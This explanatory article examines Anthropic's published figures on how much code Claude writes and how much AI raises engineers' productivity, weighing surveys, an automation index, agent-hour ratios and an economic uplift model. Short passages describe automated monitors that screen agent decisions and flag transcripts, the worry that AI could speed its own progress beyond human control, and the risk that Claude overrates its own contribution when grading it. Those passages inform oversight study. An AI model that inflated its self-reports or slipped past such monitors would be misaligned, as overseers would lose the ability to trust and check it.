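Legal liability is a stronger reason to trust the number than the review is. Anthropic filed under the Securities Act of 1933. Section 11 lets people who bought the shares sue if the registration statement contained an untrue statement of a material fact, meaning one that a reasonable investor would care about, without having to prove that the company intended to deceive them. The directors, the executives who signed and the banks that sold the shares are also liable, but unlike the company, they can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. Damages can't exceed the offering price, but that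 limit is high. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that the sale had closed with 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, which comes to about $93.5 billion.

Rao's podcast remark carried far less legal risk, because an investor suing over it would generally have to show that he knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

Legal liability only partly guarantees that the figure is accurate, though. An investor would struggle to prove that "more than 90 percent of contributions" is false when the company has not defined a contribution, and would also have to persuade a court that the difference between, say, 87 and 91 percent mattered to anyone buying the stock. The law makes it very unlikely that Anthropic invented the figure, or that Claude's share was 60 percent by every sensible way of counting, but it puts much less pressure on the company to choose the most informative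 definition over the most flattering one.

Anthropic has several reasons to prefer a flattering figure, most obviously to advertise Claude Code. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* groups the code share with revenue per employee as part of Anthropic's pitch to be a model of productivity for the AI age. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing, describes the core of the business plan as "closing the loop", which means using each version of Claude to build the next. It reports that Anthropic tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. A high share of code is the simplest evidence that the plan is working.

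In June, Anthropic published a measured figure of 80 percent, about ten points lower than the one its executives were quoting, and explained the difference. A company interested only in advertising would have had no reason to publish the lower figure. Anthropic also has something to lose from a high number, because the more of its own development Claude does, the more urgent the worry that AI is speeding up its own progress beyond human control. The company lists that danger in the same filing. These points don't make the figure neutral, but they are evidence that Anthropic's motives aren't purely promotional.

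In an outside review in May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI doing AI research. METR thought that a staff survey on the use of Claude provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the way the questions were framed. It also objected to how Anthropic had presented the evidence. The review concerned opinions, not the code count, which is easier to check.

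Outsiders may get a better opportunity to check Anthropic's claims. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the company published three measurements meant to help the public follow the pace of AI development. Anthropic also repeated a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organizations within the company. According to Ghaffary, they would have access to internal processes, systems and data comparable to that of employees. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as committing Anthropic to this step on its own, while the company wants its other proposals for slowing AI development to apply to the whole industry.

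An evaluator with that access could test the 90 percent figure in a few days, once someone had told her what counts as a contribution. She would draw 400 lines at random from everything Anthropic merged in September, each from a different pull request, and trace each one to its source through the commit history and the Claude Code transcripts. If the true share is 90 percent, her estimate would land within about three points of it 19 times out of 20. She would also learn what fraction of the lines came from ordinary code generators, and how often the pipeline credits Claude with something a person typed.

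## How much do Anthropic's engineers rely on Claude?

An engineer can let Claude write nearly all her code and still spend the whole day choosing the task, correcting the agent and reading the result. To find out how its staff work, Anthropic has surveyed them repeatedly since 2025, used Claude to grade a sample of the company's work records, and counted the hours its agents run.

The most detailed survey dates from August 2025. Anthropic questioned 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them at length, and analyzed 200,000 transcripts of its own Claude Code sessions from February and August of that year. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reported the results in December. The best models at the time of the survey were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which were much weaker than those staff had a year later.

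### What staff reported in August 2025

On average, staff said they used Claude in 59 percent of their work and got 50 percent more done because of it. They estimated that a year earlier they had used it in 28 percent of their work, with a 20 percent gain. One in seven thought Claude had more than doubled their productivity. Debugging was the most common use, with 55 percent of respondents using Claude for it every day, compared with 42 percent for understanding existing code and 37 percent for building new features.

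Yet more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0 to 20 percent of their work. A month later, Amodei said Claude wrote 70 to 90 percent of the company's code. Both can be true, because an engineer who checks every step may still have Claude write the code. Some staff also seem to have taken "fully delegate" to mean no checking at all, and others light checking.

Respondents estimated that 27 percent of their Claude-assisted work would not have been done without Claude, including dashboards, documentation, tests and experiments that would have taken too much effort by hand. Combined with the other averages, this gives a rough idea of what the 50 percent gain consisted of. Suppose an engineer used to get 100 units of work done and now gets 150. Claude is involved in 59 percent of that, or about 89 units, and 27 percent of those, about 24 units, would not have been done otherwise. Nearly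 half of her 50 extra units are therefore things that no one had thought worth the effort before. Some may turn out to be valuable, but on average they are probably worth less than the work her team would have done anyway. The calculation is crude, since averages from separate questions don't multiply exactly and some respondents may have measured work in hours and others in results.

For almost every type of task, staff reported spending slightly less time and producing considerably more with Claude. But some spent much longer on tasks when they used it, because they had to clean up its code or work to understand code they hadn't written.

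### Remembering a year ago

Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* begins by asking for the respondent's name, so engineers were not anonymous when they told their employer how useful they found its product. The respondents were also partly self-selected. Of the 132, 68 answered a notice in internal chat channels, and the other 64 were among 207 people messaged directly, a response rate of 31 percent. People with strong feelings about Claude were probably more likely to reply. Anthropic lists both problems among the study's limitations and recommends anonymous surveys in future.

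Most of the percentages come from bands 20 points wide. Staff were asked how much of their work involved Claude and could choose 0–20, 20–40, 40–60, 60–80 or 80–100 percent. To get an average of 59, Anthropic must have replaced each band with a single number, presumably its midpoint. Each person's estimate is within 10 points of the midpoint of their band, so the true average lies between 49 and 69 percent for August 2025 and between 18 and 38 percent for the year before. Use therefore rose by at least 11 points. The bands are too wide to show that it doubled, but it must have come close unless the errors ran strongly in one direction.

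The productivity question has a different problem, because its highest answer, "more than 100 percent", had no upper limit, and 14 percent of staff chose it. If Anthropic counted those people as 110 percent more productive but they were really 300 percent more productive, the average gain was about 77 percent rather than 50 percent.

Memory is a bigger source of error. Few people could accurately recall what share of their work involved AI a year ago, and an engineer who has come to depend on a tool may understate how much she used it before. Some respondents may also have been working elsewhere a year earlier. The form includes a question about when each person joined Anthropic, but the published results don't separate newcomers from the rest.

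The form's questions about the past cover "Claude/other AI tools", while its questions about the present cover only Claude. The 28 percent for past use therefore includes rival products, which makes the rise look smaller than it was. Anthropic nevertheless describes that figure as use of Claude.

The comparison supports the claim that use of AI and its perceived benefit both rose a good deal in a year, which is plausible because Claude Code did not exist in August 2024. But the comparison does not support a precise multiple, such as the "2-3x" in Anthropic's summary.

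### What the transcripts add

The Claude Code transcripts don't depend on anyone's memory, and they show people handing over longer stretches of work. Anthropic compared sessions from February and August 2025:

| Measure | February 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest run of actions without human input, average per session | 9.8 | 21.2 |
| Human messages per session | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Estimated difficulty, from 1 (basic edits) to 5 (weeks or months of expert work) | 3.2 | 3.8 |
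| Share of sessions implementing new features | 14.3 percent | 36.9 percent |
| Share of sessions on code design or planning | 1.0 percent | 9.9 percent |

The first row gives the longest run in each session, so a typical run was shorter. The last two rows are shares of a sample, so they cannot show whether people did more or less of anything in total. If staff ran three times as many sessions in August as in February, they could have done much more debugging with Claude even if debugging made up a smaller share of sessions.

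Teams used Claude for different tasks. Building new features made up 54.6 percent of use on the pre-training team, which helps train Claude, and many of these features were extra experiments. Understanding code made up 48.9 percent of use on the security team, which often wanted to judge the risks in an unfamiliar part of the codebase. Employees in non-technical jobs mostly used Claude for debugging.

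In interviews, engineers said they delegated work that was easy to check, self-contained, dull or unimportant, and work in areas they knew little about. They kept design decisions and anything that depended on knowing how the company worked. One would not use Claude for a task of less than ten minutes. Another found that explaining his team's codebase to Claude took longer than making the change himself. A security engineer called one of Claude's solutions "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a talented junior colleague might propose, with a flaw that took experience to see.

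Many engineers had started with small questions and moved on to bigger ones as their trust grew. One compared this to using Google Maps, at first only for unknown routes and eventually for the daily commute. Several said the limit of what they would delegate to Claude kept changing, and later surveys suggest it has changed since.

### Four times the output

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from across its research teams about Mythos Preview, a far stronger model than those of the previous summer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with it as without any AI. The comparison covered the kinds of projects people would have worked on even without AI, so it should exclude the dashboards that nobody would otherwise have built. The system card for Claude Opus 4.7 describes the method further.

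The two surveys' figures, 1.5 times and 4 times, are not directly comparable. The first is an average for engineers and researchers, and the second is a median for research teams. The baselines also differ, and respondents could not have reported a fourfold gain on the 2025 form because it had a single option for all gains above a doubling.

For a researcher to produce four times as much in the same hours, Claude would have to save at least three quarters of the time she used to spend on each project, including the time for meetings, reading and deciding what to do. Only seven months earlier, most surveyed staff had said they could fully hand over a fifth of their work or less. The two answers don't contradict each other, because Claude can also save time on tasks that people still supervise, but the change is very large.

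Early in 2026, Amodei gave Patel a far lower guess of 15 to 20 percent for the total speed-up from coding models. He may have been estimating how much faster the whole company moved, which depends on things no individual controls, such as the computing power available for experiments. Someone who finishes her analysis four times as fast may still wait days for a training run. Even so, one of the two numbers is probably fairly inaccurate.

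Anthropic expects that the true gain in March was "somewhat lower" than the poll result, but does not say by how much. It thinks many respondents may not have considered the subtleties of the question, and it cites METR's evidence that developers overestimate how much AI helps them. It still finds it plausible that a significant fraction of technical staff do their core work several times faster with AI. METR had already criticized the framing of an earlier staff survey, and a larger sample cannot fix that problem.

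### Who leads the work?

In September 2026, Anthropic published the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which the company calls a prototype. The index estimates how far Claude has taken over the work of developing AI models, without asking staff for their impressions. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. The definitions below follow Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

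| Level | What happens | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL5, fully autonomous | AI finds the problem, decides what to do, builds and tests a solution and deploys it | None |
| AL4, "leads" | AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises | 26 percent |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large portions of a task under close human direction | At least 64 percent |
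| AL0 to AL2 | No AI, or lighter forms of assistance | Under 10 percent |

Anthropic's headline figures were that Claude leads 26 percent of the work and that more than 90 percent is at the level of collaboration or above. The 90 percent includes the 26 percent, so the third row starts at 64 percent.

Someone who hears that Claude writes more than 90 percent of the code may expect it to lead more than a quarter of the work. But Claude can write most of the lines at AL3 as well as at AL4. Suppose a team finishes 100 tasks of 100 lines each:

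- Claude leads 26 tasks and writes 99 lines in each, or 2,574 lines.
- It collaborates on 65 tasks and writes 95 lines in each, or 6,175 lines.
- It gives light help on 9 tasks and writes 30 lines in each, or 270 lines.

Claude has written 9,019 of the 10,000 lines, just over 90 percent, and more than two thirds of those lines come from tasks that a person closely directed. The two real figures also differ in scope. The index covers model development, which includes work that produces no code, such as deciding which experiment to run. The code share covers the company's whole codebase, including its products.

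To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records for July 2026, including Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff did this work and how much AI was involved, and a separate Claude assigned the level of AI involvement. The Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家) reported these details in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

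This procedure avoids relying on people who may overstate their own productivity, but it has Claude judge its own contribution. Claude may be too generous to itself or misread who did what. The records are also biased, because they include everything an agent does but not, for example, a researcher changing her mind on a walk. Both problems would probably raise the score. Having people grade a sample of the tasks they had worked on would show by how much.

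The share of work that Claude leads has risen fastest, from below 1 percent in February 2026. Part of the rise could come from the scale, since a task counts in full once it crosses from AL3 to AL4. If much of the work was just below that line in the spring, a modest improvement in the models could have moved a quarter of it across. The increase is still probably real, because it is hard to see how a grading error alone could produce it in six months.

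### Six agent hours to one

A month later Anthropic published a study of its own workforce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) drew on employment records, data on AI use, calendars, surveys, hiring assessments and 17 interviews. According to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, two of the four authors are economists at Anthropic, Nathan Wilmers is a professor at MIT, and Regina Catipon works at the software company Atlassian.

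Agents at Anthropic first worked more hours than people in March 2026, counting both the agents that employees direct and those that run on their own. By August, the employee-directed agents alone worked six hours for every human hour. In the research organizations, the ratio was 19 to one, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*.

The ratio of six agent hours to one human hour assumes that each employee works 40 hours a week. Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales* reports that agent hours are the total running time of every agent and any helpers it started, excluding waits of more than 30 minutes. Six to one therefore means about 240 agent hours per employee per week, or one or two agents running day and night. If staff really work 60 hours a week, the ratio drops to four to one. The ratio measures activity rather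 than value, since an agent may do in ten minutes what takes a person a day, or spend three hours on something useless.

Claude agents spend about 80 percent of the time in interactive sessions waiting for a person to reply. Wilmers and colleagues take this as a sign that human attention limits what the agents can do. One engineer described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention".

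Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, accepts that people have become the bottleneck. But *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) notes that the account it responds to never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. It may not, because an agent costs money only when it computes, and leaving one idle is a loss only if its next task was worth doing.

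Hochstein also relates the findings to cognitive systems engineering, a field that grew up in the 1980s around the automation of safety-critical systems. Its central idea is that automation changes the work people do instead of simply reducing it. Anthropic's data fit this well. The share of interactive sessions spent on "meta-work", such as building tools to monitor and coordinate agents, rose from 10 percent in autumn 2025 to 22 percent in spring 2026. Even if Claude has made researchers four times as productive, the median employee spent 20 percent more time in meetings than a year earlier, and technical staff who manage nobody spent 16 percent more.

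Anthropic's engineers and researchers can't read everything their agents write. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that an employee in engineering or research would need 424 hours a week to read the output of their interactive sessions, and a week has only 168. The estimate is 43 hours in finance and accounting and 35 in sales. Anthropic's own summary gives a lower figure for non-technical employees, half a working week, which may describe the typical person rather than these departments. Good supervision doesn't require reading every word, since much of the output is commentary on intermediate steps. Still, an engineer who spent a 40-hour week only reading would get through less than a tenth of the output.

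Software does much of the checking instead. According to Mint, one monitor examined more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026, before the agents acted on them, and blocked about one in 47,000. Another checks sessions afterward and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 a week reach a person.

### More output in every department

Wilmers and colleagues also measured employees' output. Between December 2025 and May 2026, commits per engineer rose 5.1 times. Data queries per data scientist and contracts processed per legal employee each rose 3.1 times, deals closed per salesperson rose 1.7 times, and invoices per accounts-payable employee rose 1.4 times.

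Increases are smaller in jobs that depend more on other people, and even these are hard to attribute to AI. Salespeople may have closed more deals because more companies wanted Claude. The number of commits is also an imprecise measure, since an agent that saves its work in smaller steps makes more commits for the same amount of code.

The study compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who did not adopt them during the period studied. The adopters' code output rose sharply after they started. This is better evidence of the tools' effect than a company-wide average, because general growth at Anthropic would have affected both groups. But the engineers chose when to start, and those with a big project ahead had the most reason to, so they might have written more code that month anyway.

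Coding has also spread to non-engineers. Coding sessions among non-technical employees rose from two a month in August 2025 to 90 in May 2026, Financial Express reports, and one sales representative built a custom dashboard and sales pipeline in three to four hours. Managers doubled their number of commits, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*.

### Fewer junior hires

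Junior employees made up 27 percent of Anthropic's new technical hires in early 2025 and 9 percent by 2026. Their share of all technical staff fell from 21 to 14 percent. The number of juniors still grew, although headlines can suggest that they are disappearing from the company. Anthropic tripled in size in a year while the technical departments' share of staff fell from 61 to 56 percent, so those departments grew about 2.75 times. Even with the smaller share, that leaves around 1.8 times as many juniors as before.

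Several findings suggest that Claude is a cause of the fall in junior hiring. In January 2026, soon after job postings for juniors began to fall sharply, teams that used Claude heavily started discussing their lower need for juniors. In an April survey of Anthropic's managers, roughly one in three in machine learning and one in five in software engineering attributed a cut in their own hiring to AI. The number of juniors also grew more slowly in jobs where staff used Claude for more complex work, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* by 腾讯科技, Tencent's technology news service.

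None of this proves the case, as Diario TI points out. Most managers in both groups did not report hiring less because of AI. A company that has become famous and rich can also attract experienced engineers who would not have applied two years earlier, and one tripling in size needs people who can work without much training. Relying on managers' explanations alone would be circular, but the timing and the differences between jobs make AI a likely part of the cause.

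In 2024, hiring managers mentioned a candidate's record with AI tools in about 5 percent of assessments for technical jobs, and by 2026 that rate had tripled. They also write more about autonomy and judgment, while domain expertise takes up a smaller part of their assessments. Anthropic is building an early-warning system to find jobs that AI threatens and move the people in them elsewhere. Mint's *AI automation reshapes recruitment as Anthropic sees entry-level hiring drop to 9%* quotes a concession by Wilmers and colleagues: "Employment protections for incumbents will not benefit those not hired to begin with."

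### Skills and colleagues

Judgment usually comes from years of doing the work by hand, and in the 2025 interviews some engineers worried about losing it. When they debugged a hard problem themselves, they read documentation and code unrelated to the fault and learned how the system fitted together, whereas Claude takes them straight to the answer. Anthropic calls this a "paradox of supervision" because people need coding skills to supervise Claude, and relying on Claude may erode those skills. One engineer worried more about becoming unable to use AI safely on important tasks than about being unable to do those tasks alone.

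Others were relaxed about losing skills. Some said they had lost only minor ones, such as making charts, or that they could relearn the rest if they had to. One doubted that coding would return to the way it was. A senior engineer thought the danger was greater for beginners, since he could check Claude's answers only because he had learned the hard way. Some occasionally solve a problem without Claude to stay in practice.

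Claude has also replaced some conversations between colleagues. One employee said that 80 to 90 percent of his questions now went to Claude. About half of those interviewed saw no change in how their teams worked together, and some were glad to stop taking up other people's time. A senior engineer was sad that juniors came to him less often, although he thought they got better answers and learned faster.

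Staff comments from spring 2026 are starker. One person quoted in *When AI builds itself* said work used to run on small favors, such as helping someone get a script working, which left people a little in each other's debt. Claude is faster and creates no debt, the person said, but each request to it is "a lost bid for human collaboration". Another said that on days when everything works, it can feel like "nothing I do matters", and when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

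## How much more do Anthropic's engineers produce?

Anthropic told investors that its average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, Business Standard reported. The amount of useful work has almost certainly grown far less. Kwa, the METR researcher, worked from an earlier figure of 8 times and estimated the gain for an individual researcher at around two and a half times. Anthropic says that AI has not yet doubled the speed of its research as a whole.

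### From 1.67 times to 45 times

| Period | What Anthropic counted | Compared with | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Merged pull requests per engineer per day | Before its engineers adopted Claude Code | 1.67 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Merged lines per contributor per day | 2021 to 2024 | 2.5 |
| First quarter of 2026 | Merged lines per contributor per day | 2021 to 2024 | 5.8 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | Merged lines per contributor per day | 2021 to 2024 | 8 |
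| Third quarter of 2026 | Code contributed to the codebase per engineer per day | 2024 | More than 45 |

The 67 percent rise in pull requests comes from the same 2025 study as the survey of 132 staff. It isn't part of the same series as the rows below it, because pull requests vary in size. The number of lines rose by more than 67 percent if Claude made each request longer, and by less if engineers began splitting their work into smaller ones.

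The next three figures come from a bar chart in *When AI builds itself*, which describes the baseline in two ways. The introduction compares the second quarter of 2026 with 2021 to 2025, and the main text compares it with 2024. The inconsistency probably doesn't matter much. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, so averaging those four years should give nearly the same baseline as using 2024 alone. Including 2025 would raise the baseline, since output had started to climb by then. If output in 2025 averaged 1.5 times the earlier level, the five-year average would be 1.1 times that level, and 8 times that average would be 8.8 times the 2024 level.

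Anthropic also switches between what engineers ship "on average" and what "the typical engineer" merges. The two could differ widely if a few people each run dozens of agents, and the prospectus gives only an average.

The denominator may matter more. Kwa notes that the chart counts anyone who authored a change in the previous twelve months as an active contributor, so a salesperson who merged one dashboard counts as much as a full-time engineer. The prospectus instead gives a figure per engineer. Suppose 1,000 engineers and 500 other employees together merge 300,000 lines a day. That is 200 lines per contributor, but if the company divides everyone's code by the number of engineers, the figure is 300, which is 50% higher for the same code.

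No such change comes close to explaining the jump from 8 to 45, a more than fivefold increase in one quarter. The two previous increases were 2.3-fold and 1.4-fold. Anthropic published the figure of 8 in early June, so it probably covers only about the first half of the second quarter. Kwa's rough extrapolation gives more than 10 by the end of June, but output would still have had to more than quadruple from there to reach 45.

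Some of the jump is surely real. By September, Anthropic's staff had newer, stronger models and used them far more. According to Business Standard, the company's internal Claude usage, valued at the prices customers pay, rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. Code volume per engineer rose only about eightfold between the first and third quarters. Even if the number of engineers doubled, the value of the Claude usage for each merged line rose more than tenfold. Much of that usage went into experiments, training data and evaluations, which can be valuable without adding code.

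The cost of internal usage is large enough to affect how the multiples should be interpreted. In April 2026 that usage was worth more than the company's monthly spending on staff, excluding stock-based pay. An engineer who merges many times her old output is therefore also using computing power worth about as much as her salary, and by September probably much more. Anthropic's costs are lower than its customer prices, but it could otherwise use that computing power to serve customers.

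Anthropic calls the 8-fold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because line counts measure quantity, not quality. It also says it doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write. That removes the most obvious reason to pad the count, but employees' enthusiasm for the product they build could still inflate it.

The 45 appears in the prospectus alongside another measure of productivity, revenue per employee, which Mint reports rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year. Revenue also depends on customers' demand for AI, prices and how much computing power the company can buy. The firm Anima pointed out in an analysis cited by Infobae that such figures don't establish that Claude caused the growth, or that human engineers are no longer needed.

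### Who wrote the rest?

Anthropic publishes both the share of its code that Claude writes and the volume of code per engineer, so readers can calculate how much of it comes from people and other tools. If an engineer merges M times as much code as in 2024, and Claude wrote a share s of it, the rest is M × (1 − s) times an engineer's 2024 output.

| Period | Volume | Claude's share | Claude's code | The remainder |
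|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | 2.5 | About 50 percent, on Greenblatt's estimate | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 8 | More than 80 percent in May | More than 6.4 | Up to 1.6 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | More than 45 | More than 90 percent in September | More than 40 | Up to about 4.5 |

The shares describe single months and the volumes whole quarters, so the results are approximate.

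In autumn 2025, the remainder was slightly more than everything an engineer merged in 2024. Claude's code had apparently added to what people wrote without replacing much of it. By the third quarter of 2026, the remainder could be as large as 4.5 times the 2024 amount, and that can't be hand-written code. Engineers would have to type that much while also directing several agents and sitting in more meetings, and some people at the company have stopped typing code altogether.

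So either Claude's true share was well above 90 percent, or people didn't write most of the remainder. If engineers still typed as much code as they did in 2024, which is a generous assumption, their code made up about 2 percent of the total. The other 8 points or so would be Claude's code that the attribution pipeline missed and files that ordinary tools generated.

Generated code could also distort the figures in the opposite direction. When Claude adds a software package, the accompanying generated lines end up in a commit that credits Claude. If the pipeline counts every line in such a commit as Claude's, then Claude's share and the total volume both include code that neither a person nor an AI wrote. Anthropic would have to separate the generated files to show how much of the 45 they account for.

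Claude's share of the code is also becoming less informative as it nears 100 percent. Between the second and third quarters it rose by only about ten points, while the amount of code Claude wrote per engineer rose more than sixfold.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law sets a ceiling on what faster coding can do for an engineer. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made the argument in 1967 about machines with many processors. If a task takes up a fraction p of the time and becomes g times faster, while the rest stays as it was, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

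1 / ((1 − p) + p/g)

For an engineer who used to spend half her time coding, p is 0.5. If she codes 8 times faster, her whole job goes 1.78 times faster. If she codes 45 times faster, it goes 1.96 times faster, close to the maximum of 2. To reach the fourfold gain that Anthropic's researchers estimated for themselves, she would also have to halve the time she spends on everything else.

Anthropic sees signs of this inside the company. Besides the bottleneck in code review, it reports a rapid increase in new ideas, tools and simulations, far more than it can pursue. Someone has to choose which ones to pursue, and that work hasn't sped up to match.

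But Amdahl's law assumes that the mix of work stays fixed. Under that assumption, an engineer who finishes twice as many projects merges twice as much code. Anthropic's engineers were merging 8 times as much by the second quarter of 2026. Kwa points out that this is impossible, however fast coding becomes, if coding and other work must stay in fixed proportions. So either people found ways to replace some thinking, reading or waiting with extra code, or many of the extra lines were worth less than the old ones.

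Both are plausible. A researcher who can't decide which of ten experiments is most promising can now write the code for all ten. That is a gain, though probably less than tenfold.

### Kwa's estimate

Kwa's July 2026 note tries to estimate researcher uplift, the gain to one person rather than to the whole company. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a way to interpret such estimates. An uplift of 4 means that Anthropic would be indifferent between its present situation and one where its technical staff had no AI but did four hours' work in every hour without burning out.

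He starts from a standard formula in economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

Y = C^β × N^(1 − β)

Here Y is research output, C is the quantity of code, N is the quantity of everything else a researcher does, and β is the share of time she spent coding before AI. With β at 0.5, a 10 percent increase in code raises output by about 5 percent. If code grows by a factor M and everything else stays the same, the uplift is

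U = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is the square root of 8, or 2.83. This is above Amdahl's ceiling of 2 because, in the formula, extra code can partly make up for a lack of other work.

Half is roughly the median answer Kwa got when he asked people what share of time spent coding was reasonable. He admits substantial uncertainty and says a fuller analysis should vary the share. The uplift is 1.7 if researchers spent a quarter of their time coding, exactly 2 if they spent a third, and 4.3 if they spent 70 percent. Kwa's headline claim that the uplift is more than 2 therefore holds only if researchers spent over a third of their time coding in 2024. That seems likely for engineers and less certain for senior researchers.

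### Why the answer barely changes near 8

Cobb-Douglas fixes how easily code can replace other work. Kwa uses a more general formula that lets this vary through a parameter σ, the elasticity of substitution. At σ = 0, more code is useless without more of the other work, and vice versa. At σ = 1, the formula reduces to Cobb-Douglas. At higher values, a researcher can increasingly get by with code alone.

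Let g be the number of times more code she writes in an hour of coding, and suppose that she always splits her time in the most productive way. Two equations then link the quantities:

U = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ − 1)

Anthropic has published M but not g or σ. For each value of σ, one can solve for the g that would produce 8 times the code and then calculate the uplift. Kwa's results hardly move:

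- At σ = 0.5, the researcher codes 23 times faster and soon has all the code she can use, so she spends only 17 percent of her time on it. The uplift is 2.75.
- At σ = 1, she codes 8 times faster and still spends half her time on it. The uplift is 2.83.
- At σ = 2, she codes only 4.8 times faster, but code is so useful that it takes up 83 percent of her time. The uplift is 2.91.

To produce 8 times as much code, an engineer needs either a huge speed-up on work of limited value or a modest speed-up on work that she can use almost without limit. Her output rises by about the same amount in both cases.

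That the two cases match so closely is a numerical coincidence. For values of σ near 1, a change in σ moves the logarithm of U by about

β(1 − β) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)

The term in square brackets is zero when ln M is 2, which means M is about 7.4. Anthropic's 8 happens to be close to that.

Kwa also splits code into low-stakes and high-stakes work, assuming that AI speeds up the low-stakes kind much more. If each made up half of coding time before AI, engineers would have to write low-stakes code about 23 times faster and high-stakes code 2.8 times faster to produce 8 times the code. The uplift then falls to 2.5. Across the mixes he considers plausible, it ranges from 2.3 to 2.7.

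He concludes that coding agents alone probably gave Anthropic's researchers an uplift of more than 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. This is his personal opinion, and others at METR disagree with both his assumptions and his conclusion. Claude checked the mathematics, but no other person did.

### Is a line still worth a line?

All these estimates assume that a line of code written in 2026 is worth as much as one written in 2024. Kwa gives several reasons to doubt it.

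Claude may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's first trial of AI tools, developers' changes were between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long when they were allowed AI, based on the ten developers whose work could be compared. Kwa uses a central value of 1.83, which he calls sketchy. Dividing the 8 by 1.83 gives 4.4, and his model with two kinds of code would then give an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1.

He doubts that verbosity inflates the count by more than a factor of about two. AI already wrote most of the code by the end of 2025, and newer models don't seem much wordier, so he thinks most of the rise from 2.5 to 8 must have another cause. This argument is reasonable up to mid-2026. But he concedes that researchers with no time to read the code might let it get longer than necessary, and by that summer Anthropic's engineers had far more output than they could read.

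People also write more code that is barely useful. Kwa mentions colleagues at METR who have built a diagram of all the dependencies between a project's tasks, or redone a project's entire statistical method for one check. He does estimate a minimum value for such code. Suppose AI lets someone write a low-value tool 25 times faster than she could by hand. If she builds it instead of spending the same hour on important code, each line must be worth at least a twenty-fifth as much as a line of the important code. A researcher could still merge thousands of lines at that value and add little to her output.

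However, work that nobody would have done by hand isn't always trivial. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in the company's programming interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. No one was going to spend that long on it, so in one sense this is the kind of extra work that inflates the count, but customers who had been hitting those errors presumably valued the fixes.

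Finally, Kwa worries that researchers may not divide their time sensibly. Writing code with an agent is often more fun than writing it by hand, so people may do more of it than their projects need. He expects this problem to grow as AI gets better, whereas the effect of verbosity should stay closer to a constant factor.

The estimate may also be too low, because the model includes only AI's help with code. If AI also made reading, planning and writing 1.3 times as productive, the basic estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

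### The model at 45 times

Kwa wrote his note before Anthropic published the 45-fold figure, so the table's results for that figure are this reference's own calculation, using his model with β still at 0.5.

| σ | Uplift at 8 times the code | Uplift at 45 times | Hourly coding speed-up needed for 45 | Time spent coding at 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.75 | 3.7 | 550 times | 4 percent |
| 1 | 2.83 | 6.7 | 45 times | 50 percent |
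| 2 | 2.91 | 12.2 | 23 times | 96 percent |

The assumed value of σ hardly affected the estimated uplift at 8 times the code, but at 45 times the estimate ranges from under 4 to over 12 depending on σ. The term in square brackets, which was almost zero at 8, is about 40 times larger at 45, so the model doesn't give a usable answer unless someone measures σ.

It also has odd implications for how engineers spend their days. Kwa thought it reasonable to assume that researchers coded less than 23 times faster per hour than before AI, and that they spent more than 17 percent of their time coding. With 8 times the code, those limits ruled out only values of σ below 0.5. With 45 times the code, the limit on speed rules out everything below about 2. At the values that remain, Anthropic's engineers would be getting at least 12 times as much done and spending almost all their time coding.

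That doesn't fit the company's report that the median employee spends 20 percent more time in meetings. The limit on speed may have loosened as the models improved over the summer. But the weakest assumption is probably that a line of code from 2026 does as much as one from 2024. At σ = 1, if the true uplift were still 2.83, the 45-fold volume would contain only 8 times the useful code, and an engineer in 2026 would need between five and six lines to do the work of one from 2024. If the uplift had risen to 4, she would need nearly three. Both are believable for code that agents write and people mostly don't read.

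Anthropic could narrow this down with data it already has. Its calendars and logs would show how much time engineers now spend coding, which would help estimate σ, and a sample of merged changes would show how many lines the same feature takes now compared with 2024. Until then, the 45 mainly confirms that Claude's output has grown enormously, and the older, smaller figure is the better guide to engineers' productivity gains.

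### Has Anthropic's research sped up?

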